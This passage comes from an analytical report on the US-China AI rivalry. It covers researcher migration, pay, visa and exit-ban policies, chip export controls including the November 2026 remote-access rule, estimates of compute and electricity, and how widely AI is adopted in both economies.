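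*The Economist*, by contrast, found that the share of Chinese researchers with foreign postgraduate degrees who return home rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. Both results can be right because the two studies tracked different groups. *The Economist* compared authors at an earlier conference with those at a later one, so its later sample includes recent graduates, whereas Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who had already published at the top level by 2019. Younger researchers may be more willing to go back. Sheehan and Zhuang conclude that the United States is good at keeping Chinese researchers but may be attracting fewer new ones.

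### DeepSeek's staff and the returnees

DeepSeek is the best-known evidence that China can staff a leading laboratory from its own universities. In April 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports a July 2026 study in which Hoover and Stanford researchers argue that visa limits and export controls can no longer close the talent gap on their own, because China now produces frontier researchers who have never trained, worked or published abroad.

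These studies show that a strong laboratory can rely mostly on people who trained in China, but they provide less evidence about the rest of the industry, where researchers with foreign experience hold many of the senior positions. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who left in Sheehan and Zhuang's cohort, studied at Tsinghua and earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon before returning to found Moonshot in 2023. Yao Shunyu led work on agents at OpenAI and is now Tencent's chief AI scientist. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a former vice president of research at Google DeepMind, and Alibaba hired Zhou Hao, who had led reinforcement learning for Gemini. Liu notes that returnees are still few, but many are executives, chief scientists or professors.

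Another researcher named Yao Shunyu left Anthropic in 2025, partly because its executives had publicly called China a serious security threat, and joined Google (The New York Times' *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025)).

Three recruitment firms told the *Financial Times* that they had helped over 30 researchers move from the United States to China in 12 months, up from a handful the year before. Other researchers surely returned without a recruiter, so the true number is higher. For comparison, Qian's 35.7% would mean that about 1,250 of the researchers Ma and Yang traced were of Chinese origin and in the United States. Some move the other way, as when Meta recently recruited engineers from Alibaba.

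### Computing power and pay

Chinese laboratories are short of compute, so researchers there cannot try out as many ideas. Dan Wang adds in The Freedom Frequency that Chinese researchers go to the United States for higher salaries and to work with other talented people. Some Chinese laboratories also have fewer jobs for researchers who return. Qian reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

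Chinese universities and government institutes can offer researchers more resources. Zhu Song-Chun returned in 2020 after 28 years in the United States to found an institute for general AI in Beijing. He reportedly told a friend that he went back because China gave him resources he could never have had in the United States, not to help China win. Shenzhen also attracts robotics researchers, because it has at least 100 makers of humanoid robots and its suppliers can replace a broken part quickly.

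The evidence on pay is inconsistent. Qian says that Chinese laboratories pay roughly one eighth as much as American ones. But Mint's *China's best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* quotes a Beijing headhunter whose clients let him match or exceed Silicon Valley salaries. Ma says that pay in China is now fairly close to Silicon Valley's (InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026)). The *Financial Times* found that top researchers in China come out ahead after taxes and living costs.

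These claims probably describe different people. A headhunter recruiting from Google can offer far more than an ordinary engineer at a Chinese start-up earns. A postdoctoral researcher in Singapore told Liu about management jobs at large Chinese technology companies paying 2 to 3 million yuan a year, or roughly $300,000 to $450,000. Eight times that would be $2.4 million to $3.6 million, which may be realistic, including shares, for senior people at American frontier laboratories, but not for most AI engineers. Qian's ratio is therefore best read as a comparison of the leading laboratories, where a few very large American packages can raise the average. Chinese AI and chip companies are now giving employees shares to keep them.

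### Visas and exit bans

American policy has made it harder for Chinese researchers to enter the United States and less comfortable for them to stay. Since 2020 the government has restricted visas for graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's fusion of civilian and military technology. Prosecutors indicted several Chinese researchers, but many of the cases collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt racially profiled by the US government. The Trump administration has proposed a fee of $103,265 for each new H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled foreign workers.

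AI talent migration to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, according to a figure from Stanford's AI Index reported by The Next Web (2026). The figure covers researchers from all countries, not just China. It is consistent with the rising Chinese share of the American AI workforce, because new arrivals can fall sharply while researchers who came earlier stay. The newest rules may not yet have affected conference data, since many of the 2025 authors decided where to study years before.

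China has been recruiting researchers from abroad while restricting departures. It now has a special visa for foreign scientists and offers them generous grants, though few have come (The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026)). Since early 2025, officials have advised leading AI experts not to travel to the United States, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Liu cites. Beijing has also adopted rules that let it impose exit bans lasting months or years on citizens whose export-control violations threaten the country's industrial or technological security.

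Beijing has acted against a start-up, Manus, for moving AI engineers abroad. Its founders moved the company from China to Singapore in July 2025, partly because Washington was scrutinising an investment in it by the American firm Benchmark and partly because Anthropic had stopped serving Chinese users. After reports that Meta might buy Manus, Chinese authorities opened an investigation and reportedly barred the start-up's chief executive and chief scientist from leaving China. Regulators believed that Manus had harmed the national interest by taking 40 core engineers and their data abroad.

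The case affected other companies too. MiroMind had arranged visas in Japan and Singapore for some of its Chinese researchers so that they could use computing power there. Regulators warned the company in March 2026, and its founder has since separated the Chinese and foreign parts of the business and banned them from sharing code. Dai Mingjie, a policy researcher in Guangzhou, calls such controls defensive and limited. Ma thinks governments trying to keep talent do better with incentives than with penalties.

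### One pool of researchers or two

The American figures suggest that both countries still draw on one pool of researchers, which would be evidence of interdependence. For researchers, unlike for chips, the United States relies on China. Hindustan Times calculates that 97% of the top researchers working in China took their first degree there. If Chinese researchers stopped coming to the United States, American laboratories would lose their largest foreign source of new staff, while Chinese laboratories would lose almost no foreign staff.

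But the 97% figure makes China look more independent than it is. Yang Zhilin counts as home-grown, although he learned to do research at Carnegie Mellon and worked at Google and Meta. Dai argues that the movement of people has helped Chinese companies catch up by letting them learn faster.

The growing share of researchers who stay in China is consistent with either rivalry or a distinct innovation system. A graduate who turns down Stanford for a good job in Hangzhou is responding to a stronger industry, and graduates may keep making that choice even if relations improve. Exit bans and visa restrictions are better evidence of rivalry, since each government is trying to keep knowledge from the other. But they can't explain most of the shift up to 2025. Ma and Yang attribute it to both jobs in China's AI industry and American visa rules, and their data can't separate the two. China's strictest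 measures came too late to affect the figures much.

The 2019 cohort suggests that Beijing has little power to bring home researchers who have already settled in the United States. If researchers stopped moving between the two countries, the United States would therefore weaken slowly, as older researchers retired and fewer young ones replaced them. China would soon stop gaining returnees with recent experience at American frontier laboratories, but it would keep most of its graduates.

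## Chips, computing power and electricity

AI laboratories in China can find most of the researchers they need at home, but not the chips. American, Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies dominate the supply chain for the best AI chips, and the United States has been cutting China off from parts of it since 2019. Chinese companies have responded by building their own chips and by buying, smuggling and renting foreign ones.

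### How chips become a limit

China is closest to the leaders in chip design. Huawei and Cambricon both sell AI chips they designed themselves, but making them is harder. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes and which it is not allowed to sell to China. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has to use older machines, which can make good chips but not the best ones. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) cites Chinese contacts who think a usable domestic EUV machine is about five years away.

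SMIC has plenty of capacity for ordinary chips. Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) puts its total at about 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts its advanced capacity for 2026 at 60,000 wafers a month. If those are twelve-inch wafers, they make up about 12% of the total. That would still be enough to make tens of millions of Huawei's Ascend processors a year if SMIC used its advanced lines for nothing else.

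Memory is a much tighter constraint than processors. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory placed right next to the processor so that the processor can read data quickly. To generate each token, the chip has to read the model parameters it uses from memory. If a model uses 100 gigabytes of parameters per token and the chip reads 3,000 gigabytes a second, no user can get more than 30 tokens a second, however fast the processor is.

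Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, considers high-bandwidth memory the main limit on Huawei's production. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory and slower substitutes. With Chinese memory alone, the figure could stay around 1% through 2028. According to 80,000 Hours, only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year contain Chinese-made memory.

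Large models also need fast links between chips. Training spreads one model over thousands of chips that have to exchange results after every step, so slow links or a few faulty chips can leave the rest waiting. Serving (answering users' requests with a finished model) is easier to divide because one group of chips can handle a request without waiting for the others.

Chinese chips do better at running trained models, known as serving, than at training them. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* places Huawei's Ascend 910C close to Nvidia's H100 in raw computing power, though with less memory bandwidth, and finds that domestic chips compete in serving but "don't measure up" in training. Practitioners who spoke to Graylin rated Huawei's chips lower, about two generations behind the leading ones, and one described them as "less than H100", a chip Nvidia introduced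 in 2022. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reported that Huawei's chips went to many developers and often had defects, so no single laboratory had enough good ones for a frontier model.

### Export controls up to November 2026

The dates in the table come mainly from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) and 80,000 Hours. BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls.

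| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The US and Dutch governments stop ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China |
| October 2022 | BIS restricts China's access to advanced AI chips and to the means of making them |
| October 2023 | BIS extends the restrictions to chips sent to other countries for companies based in China |
| December 2024 | BIS adds HBM and more chipmaking equipment |
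| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, and tells chip factories to check their customers more closely |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| January 2026 | Washington approves sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and Beijing tells its companies to hold off |
| June 2026 | BIS issues guidance on sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries |
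| November 2026 | BIS restricts the renting of chips in overseas data centres |

The June guidance changed little, since overseas subsidiaries already needed permission to buy advanced chips. Liu (2026) reported in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that lawyers called it a clarification.

The November rule changed much more. Under the 2023 rules, Chinese companies could not buy the best chips, but nothing clearly stopped them from renting the same chips in someone else's data centre. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

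Since 19 November 2026, anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States has needed a licence if they know that it gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of compute. BIS measures this in total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

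989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832 TPP

The threshold is 12 million TPP, which about 758 H100s, or only four of Nvidia's newest 72-chip racks, would exceed. BIS adds up chips in different data centres if the operator runs them as one system. It treats a data centre's refusal to identify its customers as a sign that the supplier should have known.

BIS also began requiring licences for all shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion to China. About 40 countries already faced this requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). US-based companies are exempt in the five new countries if their suppliers report shipments. Microsoft, for example, can equip its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but its supplier would need one if Chinese customers would use more than the threshold amount there.

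Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. BIS says it will decide case by case but has not published its criteria. BIS also made it harder for factories abroad to produce advanced chips designed by Chinese companies. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, cites a *Financial Times* report that TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung have begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi.

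The rule has weak points. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts computing power used only to recommend content, such as the next video in a feed. The exemption matters a great deal to ByteDance, which probably accounts for most of the revenue at the largest operator in Johor, the Malaysian state where Chinese companies rent the most. BIS would have to find out whether companies were using exempted chips to recommend videos or to train a chatbot.

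The legal basis may also be open to challenge. BIS now claims its 2023 rules already prohibited much of this renting. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also asked Congress for a law giving it this power.

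China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after BIS announced the rule, accusing Washington of abusing export controls and interfering in trade between China and other countries (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. The meeting was friendly but left the dispute over chips unresolved (Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026)). The US-China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, five weeks before the licensing deadline, so China could link the truce to the rule. Its strongest countermeasure is probably its control of rare earths.

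### Seven times or sixteen times

Dan Wang writes in The Freedom Frequency that the United States has roughly seven times as much computing capacity as China, while 80,000 Hours puts it at roughly 16 times. Neither explains what it counts, and other estimates show that the ratio depends heavily on what is counted.

In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's supply of AI computing power at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A chip that does twice the work of an Nvidia H100 counts as two H100-equivalents. The estimate covers chips that Chinese companies made, bought, smuggled or rented abroad. A second ChinaTalk writer estimated how much computing power China's AI work requires and reached almost the same figure, though he warned that his method involved more guesswork.

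ChinaTalk compares this with Epoch AI's estimate that leading designers have produced 20 million chips in total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, which would be about 14 million of the 20 million. The table divides this figure by three versions of China's total, using ChinaTalk's April estimate that China rented over a third of its compute and the middle estimate of 660,000 smuggled chips from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

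| What counts as Chinese compute | H100-equivalents | American multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Everything Chinese companies can use | 2.8 million | 5 |
| The same without rented chips | about 1.9 million | 7 to 8 |
| The same without rented or smuggled chips | about 1.2 million | 12 |

These are rough calculations from estimates with different dates and methods. The 14 million leaves out smaller American owners, but counting every chip outside China as American would raise the last figure only to about 14. Wang's number is easy to reconcile with these estimates, especially if he means chips physically in China. The 80,000 Hours figure is harder to explain, because the script includes smuggled and rented chips in China's supply. The figure may be based on a lower estimate for China or a later one for the United States.

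The gap in production is much larger than the gap in total compute, because much of China's compute comes from American chips. 80,000 Hours says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI compute as China, which is plausible given Epoch's figure for Huawei and the fact that Google designs chips too. If China lost access to American chips, the gap in total compute would widen towards the gap in production as its existing ones wore out.

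China's compute is also split among at least half a dozen laboratories, which national totals don't show. Google alone holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, more than ChinaTalk's April estimate for all of China.

### Ways around the shortage and their costs

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting many of them. In July 2026 it presented the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links 8,192 chips to work as a single computer. If each chip matched an H100, which practitioners' accounts suggest is a generous assumption, the system would have about the same processing power as 50 of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks.

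Graylin considers this an expensive but viable way to train larger models. A company has to buy more chips and links, use more electricity for the same work, and pay engineers to adapt its software to Huawei's hardware. Linking more weak chips does much less to lower the cost of serving users, because it doesn't make each answer cheaper to produce.

Some Chinese companies claim they have trained large models on domestic chips. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, treats this as a claim to check against technical papers and supply-chain data. If true, it would be the best evidence so far that Chinese laboratories can do without Nvidia, although a model's size is a poor guide to its quality. ChinaTalk, by contrast, cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, that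 found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. Nvidia is not allowed to sell Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, so any laboratory that used them must have rented or smuggled them.

Chinese laboratories can get the best chips in large numbers by renting them. By November ChinaTalk, using a new model, estimated that rented chips made up about a fifth of China's compute but a third of what it could use to train the most advanced models. That third amounted to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

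Renting also has practical drawbacks. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. A greater drawback is that decisions made abroad can end access to the chips. Of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at sites with likely Chinese tenants, about 94% is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia, so a single government could cut off most of it. In early November, before the new rule, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials expressed concern.

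ChinaTalk estimates that by the end of 2028, every ten percentage points of this rented compute that the rule stops will delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month. The six-month delay in the article's title would therefore require the rule to stop about half. How much it will stop is the largest unknown in the estimate, because BIS could approve many licences and smugglers could replace some of the chips.

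Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a middle figure equal to about a third of the country's compute. Indictments and news reports account for nearly 300,000. Anything above that is an estimate of what investigators have missed, so the middle figure is much less certain than the lower one. Smugglers risk prison, and enforcement can work. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

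Chinese companies have also bought weaker chips legally. This year they bought over a million Nvidia graphics cards, the kind used for gaming and design, which fall just below the limits in American export rules.

More efficient models get more out of all these chips, as DeepSeek's did, but take engineers time to develop. Efficiency alone can't give China a lasting advantage, because the laboratories publish many of their methods and American companies can apply them to far more chips. The shortage of chips may also make models less safe. Several people told Graylin that Chinese laboratories short of compute were more likely to skimp on testing. These people want more chips, so they have an interest in saying so, but testing a model does use compute.

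These workarounds suggest that many Chinese companies, like their American rivals, want as many of the best chips as possible. Beijing has different priorities, and discouraged purchases of the H200 while ByteDance and Alibaba were asking for over a million of them abroad. The government's preference for self-reliance would probably survive an end to American controls, but the laboratories' sparing use of computing power seems much less likely to.

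### What electricity can and cannot do

Some observers expect China's electricity supply to decide the AI contest in the end. The country generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and has added about ten times as much generating capacity since 2020. Wang writes that China makes sure no data centre lacks power and that the United States has been unable to match this.

The capacity figures overstate the difference somewhat, because capacity is what a plant could produce at full power, and much of what China has added is solar and wind, which usually run well below that. But AI would need only a small part of the new capacity. If an H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, China's 2.8 million H100-equivalents would need about 4 gigawatts. If Chinese chips needed three times as much power for the same work, they would need about 12 gigawatts.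 That is under 1% of the nearly 2,000 gigawatts China has added, and it would be only a few percent of the new plants' output even if they ran at a quarter of their capacity.

Cheap power lets China tolerate inefficient chips, so Huawei can offer a system that would be unattractive where the grid has no spare capacity. Available power also speeds up construction, because a company that has the chips can connect them without waiting years for a new power line.

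But electricity cannot replace chips. At the same 1.4 kilowatts and 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for an H100 costs about $1,000 a year, while the chip cost $25,000 or more when new. Four years of free electricity would save less than a fifth of that price. Extra power also cannot add memory or speed up the links between chips. Power and buildings are of little use without the right chips and customers, as the unwanted data centres built by Chinese local governments show.

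Power is a more pressing limit in the United States than in China. ChinaTalk expects American data centres of all kinds to reach 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026, more than a quarter of the generating capacity the country has added since 2020. If grid connections and local opposition slow American construction, new chips could sit unused and the American lead over China in working compute would grow more slowly. China's electricity will matter most if the country can make or buy enough chips to use it, but Wang thinks competitive Chinese chips are at least a decade away.

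### Do controls slow China or help it?

Supporters of export controls point out that China's frontier laboratories depend on American chips, and that its own chipmakers lack the memory and machines that the controls target. 80,000 Hours argues that controls work where governments enforce them, and cites an estimate that compute alone would put China about 13 months behind. This delay is the main attraction for those who want to pace frontier AI. Even *Global Times* quotes a Chinese telecom expert, Xiang Ligang, who thinks the gap between the top models "could persist for quite some time", partly because large training clusters are so expensive.

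Opponents think that the controls hurt American companies and push their competitors to improve. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive for most of this period, has argued that selling chips to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that stronger controls have coincided with faster growth in Chinese chipmaking, and that a shortage of chips probably prompted many of the efficient methods in Chinese open models. Graylin reports that other critics argue that successful workarounds become permanent, while Washington can change its rules at any time. He thinks the controls impose real costs, but that each further tightening achieves less.

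Huang has an obvious commercial interest in his argument, but Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H200 is a better reason to doubt it. Beijing wanted its own chip industry even when it could have had American chips, so selling China more of them would probably not have kept it dependent for long. That preference also weakens the inference from the correlation that Hugging Face reports, since Chinese chipmaking would have grown without the controls, though perhaps more slowly.

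When Washington stops a Chinese company from buying Nvidia chips, it gives Huawei a customer, but restrictions on HBM and lithography machines keep Huawei from making enough chips to meet that demand. By the end of November 2026, Nvidia's shipments of Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, had halted. Ma Jihua, another Chinese analyst, told *Global Times* that a long halt could speed up the switch to domestic chips. While memory limits Huawei's output, however, extra orders can raise its prices and investment but cannot quickly increase production.

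This will change if Chinese memory production grows by 2030 as Epoch expects. Huawei could then benefit more from the extra demand that chip restrictions create. But Epoch still expects Huawei's chips to be three to four years behind Nvidia's in 2030, because Nvidia keeps improving too. Graylin cites projections from Congress that China will match the H200 in 2028, about four years after Nvidia began selling it.

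The evidence favours the view that export controls slow China down, at least until about 2030, and that the limits on memory and chipmaking machines slow it more than the ban on chips does. The prediction that controls will eventually produce a self-sufficient rival is mostly about the 2030s and could still prove right. But Beijing was already trying to build a self-sufficient chip industry, and selling China more chips would not have stopped that effort.

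## How widely AI is used in the two economies

A shortage of chips limits how good Chinese models are and how many people they can serve. But since 2025 Beijing has mostly asked for AI to be used in factories, shops, schools and offices, and many commentators believe that China is ahead in using it this way.

### The AI Plus initiative

In August 2025 the State Council (2025) told provinces and ministries to bring AI into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, public administration and global cooperation. It called for smart machinery on farms, connected cars and AI phones for consumers, and AI-assisted diagnosis in hospitals. The initiative's name, AI Plus, recalls Internet Plus, a 2015 programme, according to a *Foreign Policy* article that the Azerbaijani news site Minval summarised in Russian.

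The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new-generation smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. For 2035 it gave no percentage and said only that China will have fully entered a new "intelligent economy". Froman says the 14th Five-Year Plan sets a more ambitious requirement, to embed AI in 70%, 90% and finally 100% of key industrial sectors by the same three dates. He may have confused two documents, since the State Council's percentages are for devices and agents, not sectors.

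To reach the targets, the State Council wants agencies to buy AI products, invest state capital and share the losses, build datasets, and open pilot bases where companies can develop and test applications. It also wants rules that tolerate failed trials. Ministries have since written plans for single industries. In the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), the industry ministry (MIIT) and seven other agencies call for three to five general-purpose models in deep use in manufacturing and plan to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises, according to CSET's translation. The energy plan, also translated by CSET, covers uses such as predicting equipment failures and replacing workers in dangerous coal-mining jobs.

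Local governments have set their own targets, some with earlier deadlines than the national ones. In its AI Plus action plan of December 2025, Chongqing promised to pass 70% in 2026, a year before the national deadline, and 80% in 2027. Its AI plan for 2026–2030 returns to the national target of over 90% by 2030. Officials who once competed for promotion by reporting growth have an obvious reason to promise early success on a new measure.

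The State Council did not specify what the percentages are shares of. They could refer to people who use an AI agent, companies that use one, or devices sold with AI built in. The English translation uses "penetration rate" for 2027 and "adoption rate" for 2030, but the Chinese original uses the same term for both. The original also adds "and the like" after devices and agents, which leaves open what else counts.

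How hard it is to reach 70% by 2027 depends on what officials count. If they count phones that come with an AI assistant, China could pass 70% just because people replace their old phones, even if nobody works differently. If they count companies in which agents do a substantial part of the work, reaching 70% by then would be extraordinary. According to 赛迪研究院, a research institute linked to the industry ministry, several ministries introduced national standards in 2026 that define AI devices, sort them into levels and explain how to test them. These standards may settle which phones count, but not how to count agents.

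Gong Ke, who directs an AI strategy institute at Nankai University, discussed the State Council's "AI+" document at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. According to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*, he said it mentions neither AGI nor chips because the government puts more emphasis on spreading AI. The document does call for breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters, but he was right that most of it is about use.

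### Why use might matter more than invention

The best-known argument for paying attention to how widely a technology is used comes from Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that countries pulled ahead during past industrial revolutions mostly by gaining from general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving and can be useful in almost every industry. A common alternative explanation is that these countries dominated a new industry, such as cotton or chemicals, and collected the profits.

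A general-purpose technology does little for a country until many industries use it. A factory owner who buys an electric motor may also have to rearrange the machines, retrain the workers and find someone who can repair it. Such changes take decades to spread through an economy, and some countries make them faster than others even when all know about the invention. Ding attributes much of the difference to education and to links between researchers and industry. Having many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to a sawmill or a bank matters more than having a few brilliant inventors. The country that spreads the technology more widely has faster productivity growth for a long time, and eventually a larger economy and more power.

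A made-up example shows why using AI widely could add more to economic growth than inventing it. If companies selling AI make up 2% of an economy and grow by half, the economy grows by 1%. If AI raises output by 5% in industries that make up 60% of the economy, the economy grows by 3%, and it makes little difference whether a domestic company made the AI.

Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025) describes historical cases from Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States trained more mechanical engineers and spread machine production through more of its industries. A century later, Japan excelled at making electronics, while American companies used computers more widely. In both periods, the United States did better over the long run than the country that seemed to lead in the exciting new industry.

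The theory predicts that America's best models will not secure its position unless ordinary American companies use them well, and that the same is true of DeepSeek and China. In a *South China Morning Post* interview reposted in Climateer Invest's *China vs. USA* (2026), Ding called the contest a "diffusion marathon" that will take decades.

People who think China is ahead in spreading AI often use Ding's reasoning, but Ding himself has been sceptical about China. In EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), he called it an illusion that China was about to overtake the United States as an AI superpower, and described the country as a "fast follower".

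The theory is based on only three industrial revolutions, and a historian can usually find some reason why the eventual winner was better at using new technology. It also assumes that spreading a technology takes many skilled people. If AI agents could install themselves in a company's systems and train its staff, a shortage of engineers would matter less, and the country with the best agents might also spread them fastest. So far there is more evidence, including from Chinese hospitals, that skilled people are still needed.

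### Why the surveys disagree

The table lists the surveys that CSIS compared.

| Survey | What it counts | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations "using GenAI" | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Use of AI overall | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people who use AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |

China is well ahead in one survey, level in another and well behind in the third. The surveys measure different things, so all three could be roughly right. If 50 of a company's 1,000 employees use a chatbot, the company counts as an organisation that uses AI, though only 5% of its staff do. A country with many such companies would have a high figure for organisations and a low one for people. The SAS survey also found American organisations slightly ahead in "fully implementing" AI, which suggests that some of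 China's lead in that survey came from companies that were trying AI out.

CSIS describes the McKinsey figures in one passage as shares of organisations. But it also reports that 25% of respondents in Greater China use AI regularly for work and 31% use it both for work and privately, a total of 56%. For North America the figures are 15% and 42%, a total of 57%. The totals therefore look like shares of individual respondents who use AI at work. If so, the survey shows that professionals in both regions use AI at work about equally often, and that North Americans are more likely to use it privately as well. The survey covers people whom a consultancy can reach, and they probably use AI more than most.

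Microsoft's estimate is based largely on data from its own products, adjusted for market share and internet access. Chinese people use AI mostly through Chinese apps on phones, where Microsoft collects little data, so the Chinese figure depends more heavily on the adjustments.

### From a lower rate to more users

Even if Microsoft's percentages are right, China has more users. The number of users is the rate multiplied by the working-age population, which is about 977 million in China and 220 million in the United States:

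0.154 × 977 million ≈ 150.4 million

0.263 × 220 million ≈ 57.9 million

The share of working-age people who use AI is 1.7 times as high in the United States as in China, but China has 4.4 times as many working-age people and so has about 2.6 times as many users. If 22.5% of working-age people in China used AI, they would equal the entire working-age population of the United States.

A company that wants customers, or records of how people use its product, benefits from a large total number of users. Ding's theory is about productivity, for which the share of people using AI matters more. A country where a quarter of the workforce uses AI should gain more per worker than one where a sixth does, if both use it equally well. China can therefore have the larger market for AI while the United States gains more from it per person.

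### Figures from 2026

Later figures suggest that Microsoft's estimate for China is now too low, and it may have been too low from the start. ByteDance's chatbot alone has 380 million monthly users, according to 80,000 Hours, which is more than twice Microsoft's figure for all AI products in China a year earlier. Some of those users are children or pensioners, whom Microsoft leaves out, but they are unlikely to account for the whole difference.

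ByteDance's Doubao models processed 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, up from 63 trillion at the end of 2025, according to *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews. Divided among 380 million people, that would be over 470,000 tokens each per day, which is several novels' worth and far more than people use by chatting. Most of the tokens must therefore come from companies and from programs that call the models automatically, so businesses are probably using them heavily. Tokens are a poor measure of useful work, though, because an agent may read the same long document again at every step.

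The figures for companies are less reliable. Baidu claims that 81% of Chinese companies use agents in their core production and management, according to the same commentary. IDC, a market-research firm, found that over 60% of leading Chinese companies had begun using generative AI in core processes such as research and customer service. Leading companies should be ahead of the average, so the two figures can't both describe the same kind of use. Baidu sells agents, so it has a reason to choose a generous definition. IDC also found that over 30% of the companies using AI this way have trouble controlling its cost, which is more convincing evidence that they are actually using it.

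Public opinion may also help AI spread in China, since people who like a technology are easier to persuade to use it at work. In The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang cites a Stanford survey in which 84% of Chinese people were optimistic about AI, more than double the American share. Wang also credits China with "better joined-up efforts" to integrate AI into its economy. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece, goes further, arguing that China is probably spreading AI faster than the United States, partly because Chinese companies compete on price and speed instead of quality. An August 2026 Council on Foreign Relations podcast makes a similar criticism of the United States in its title, *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*.

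### Factory robots

China's clearest advantage is in factories. In 2024 it had 2,027,200 industrial robots in operation, compared with 393,700 in the United States, according to CSIS. China installed about 295,000 that year and the United States about 34,000, so the gap is growing. Froman writes that Chinese companies now make most of the new robots installed in China. He also cites an estimate by China's industry ministry that over 60% of large manufacturers would have adopted some form of AI in manufacturing by the end of 2025, though "some form" could include very limited use.

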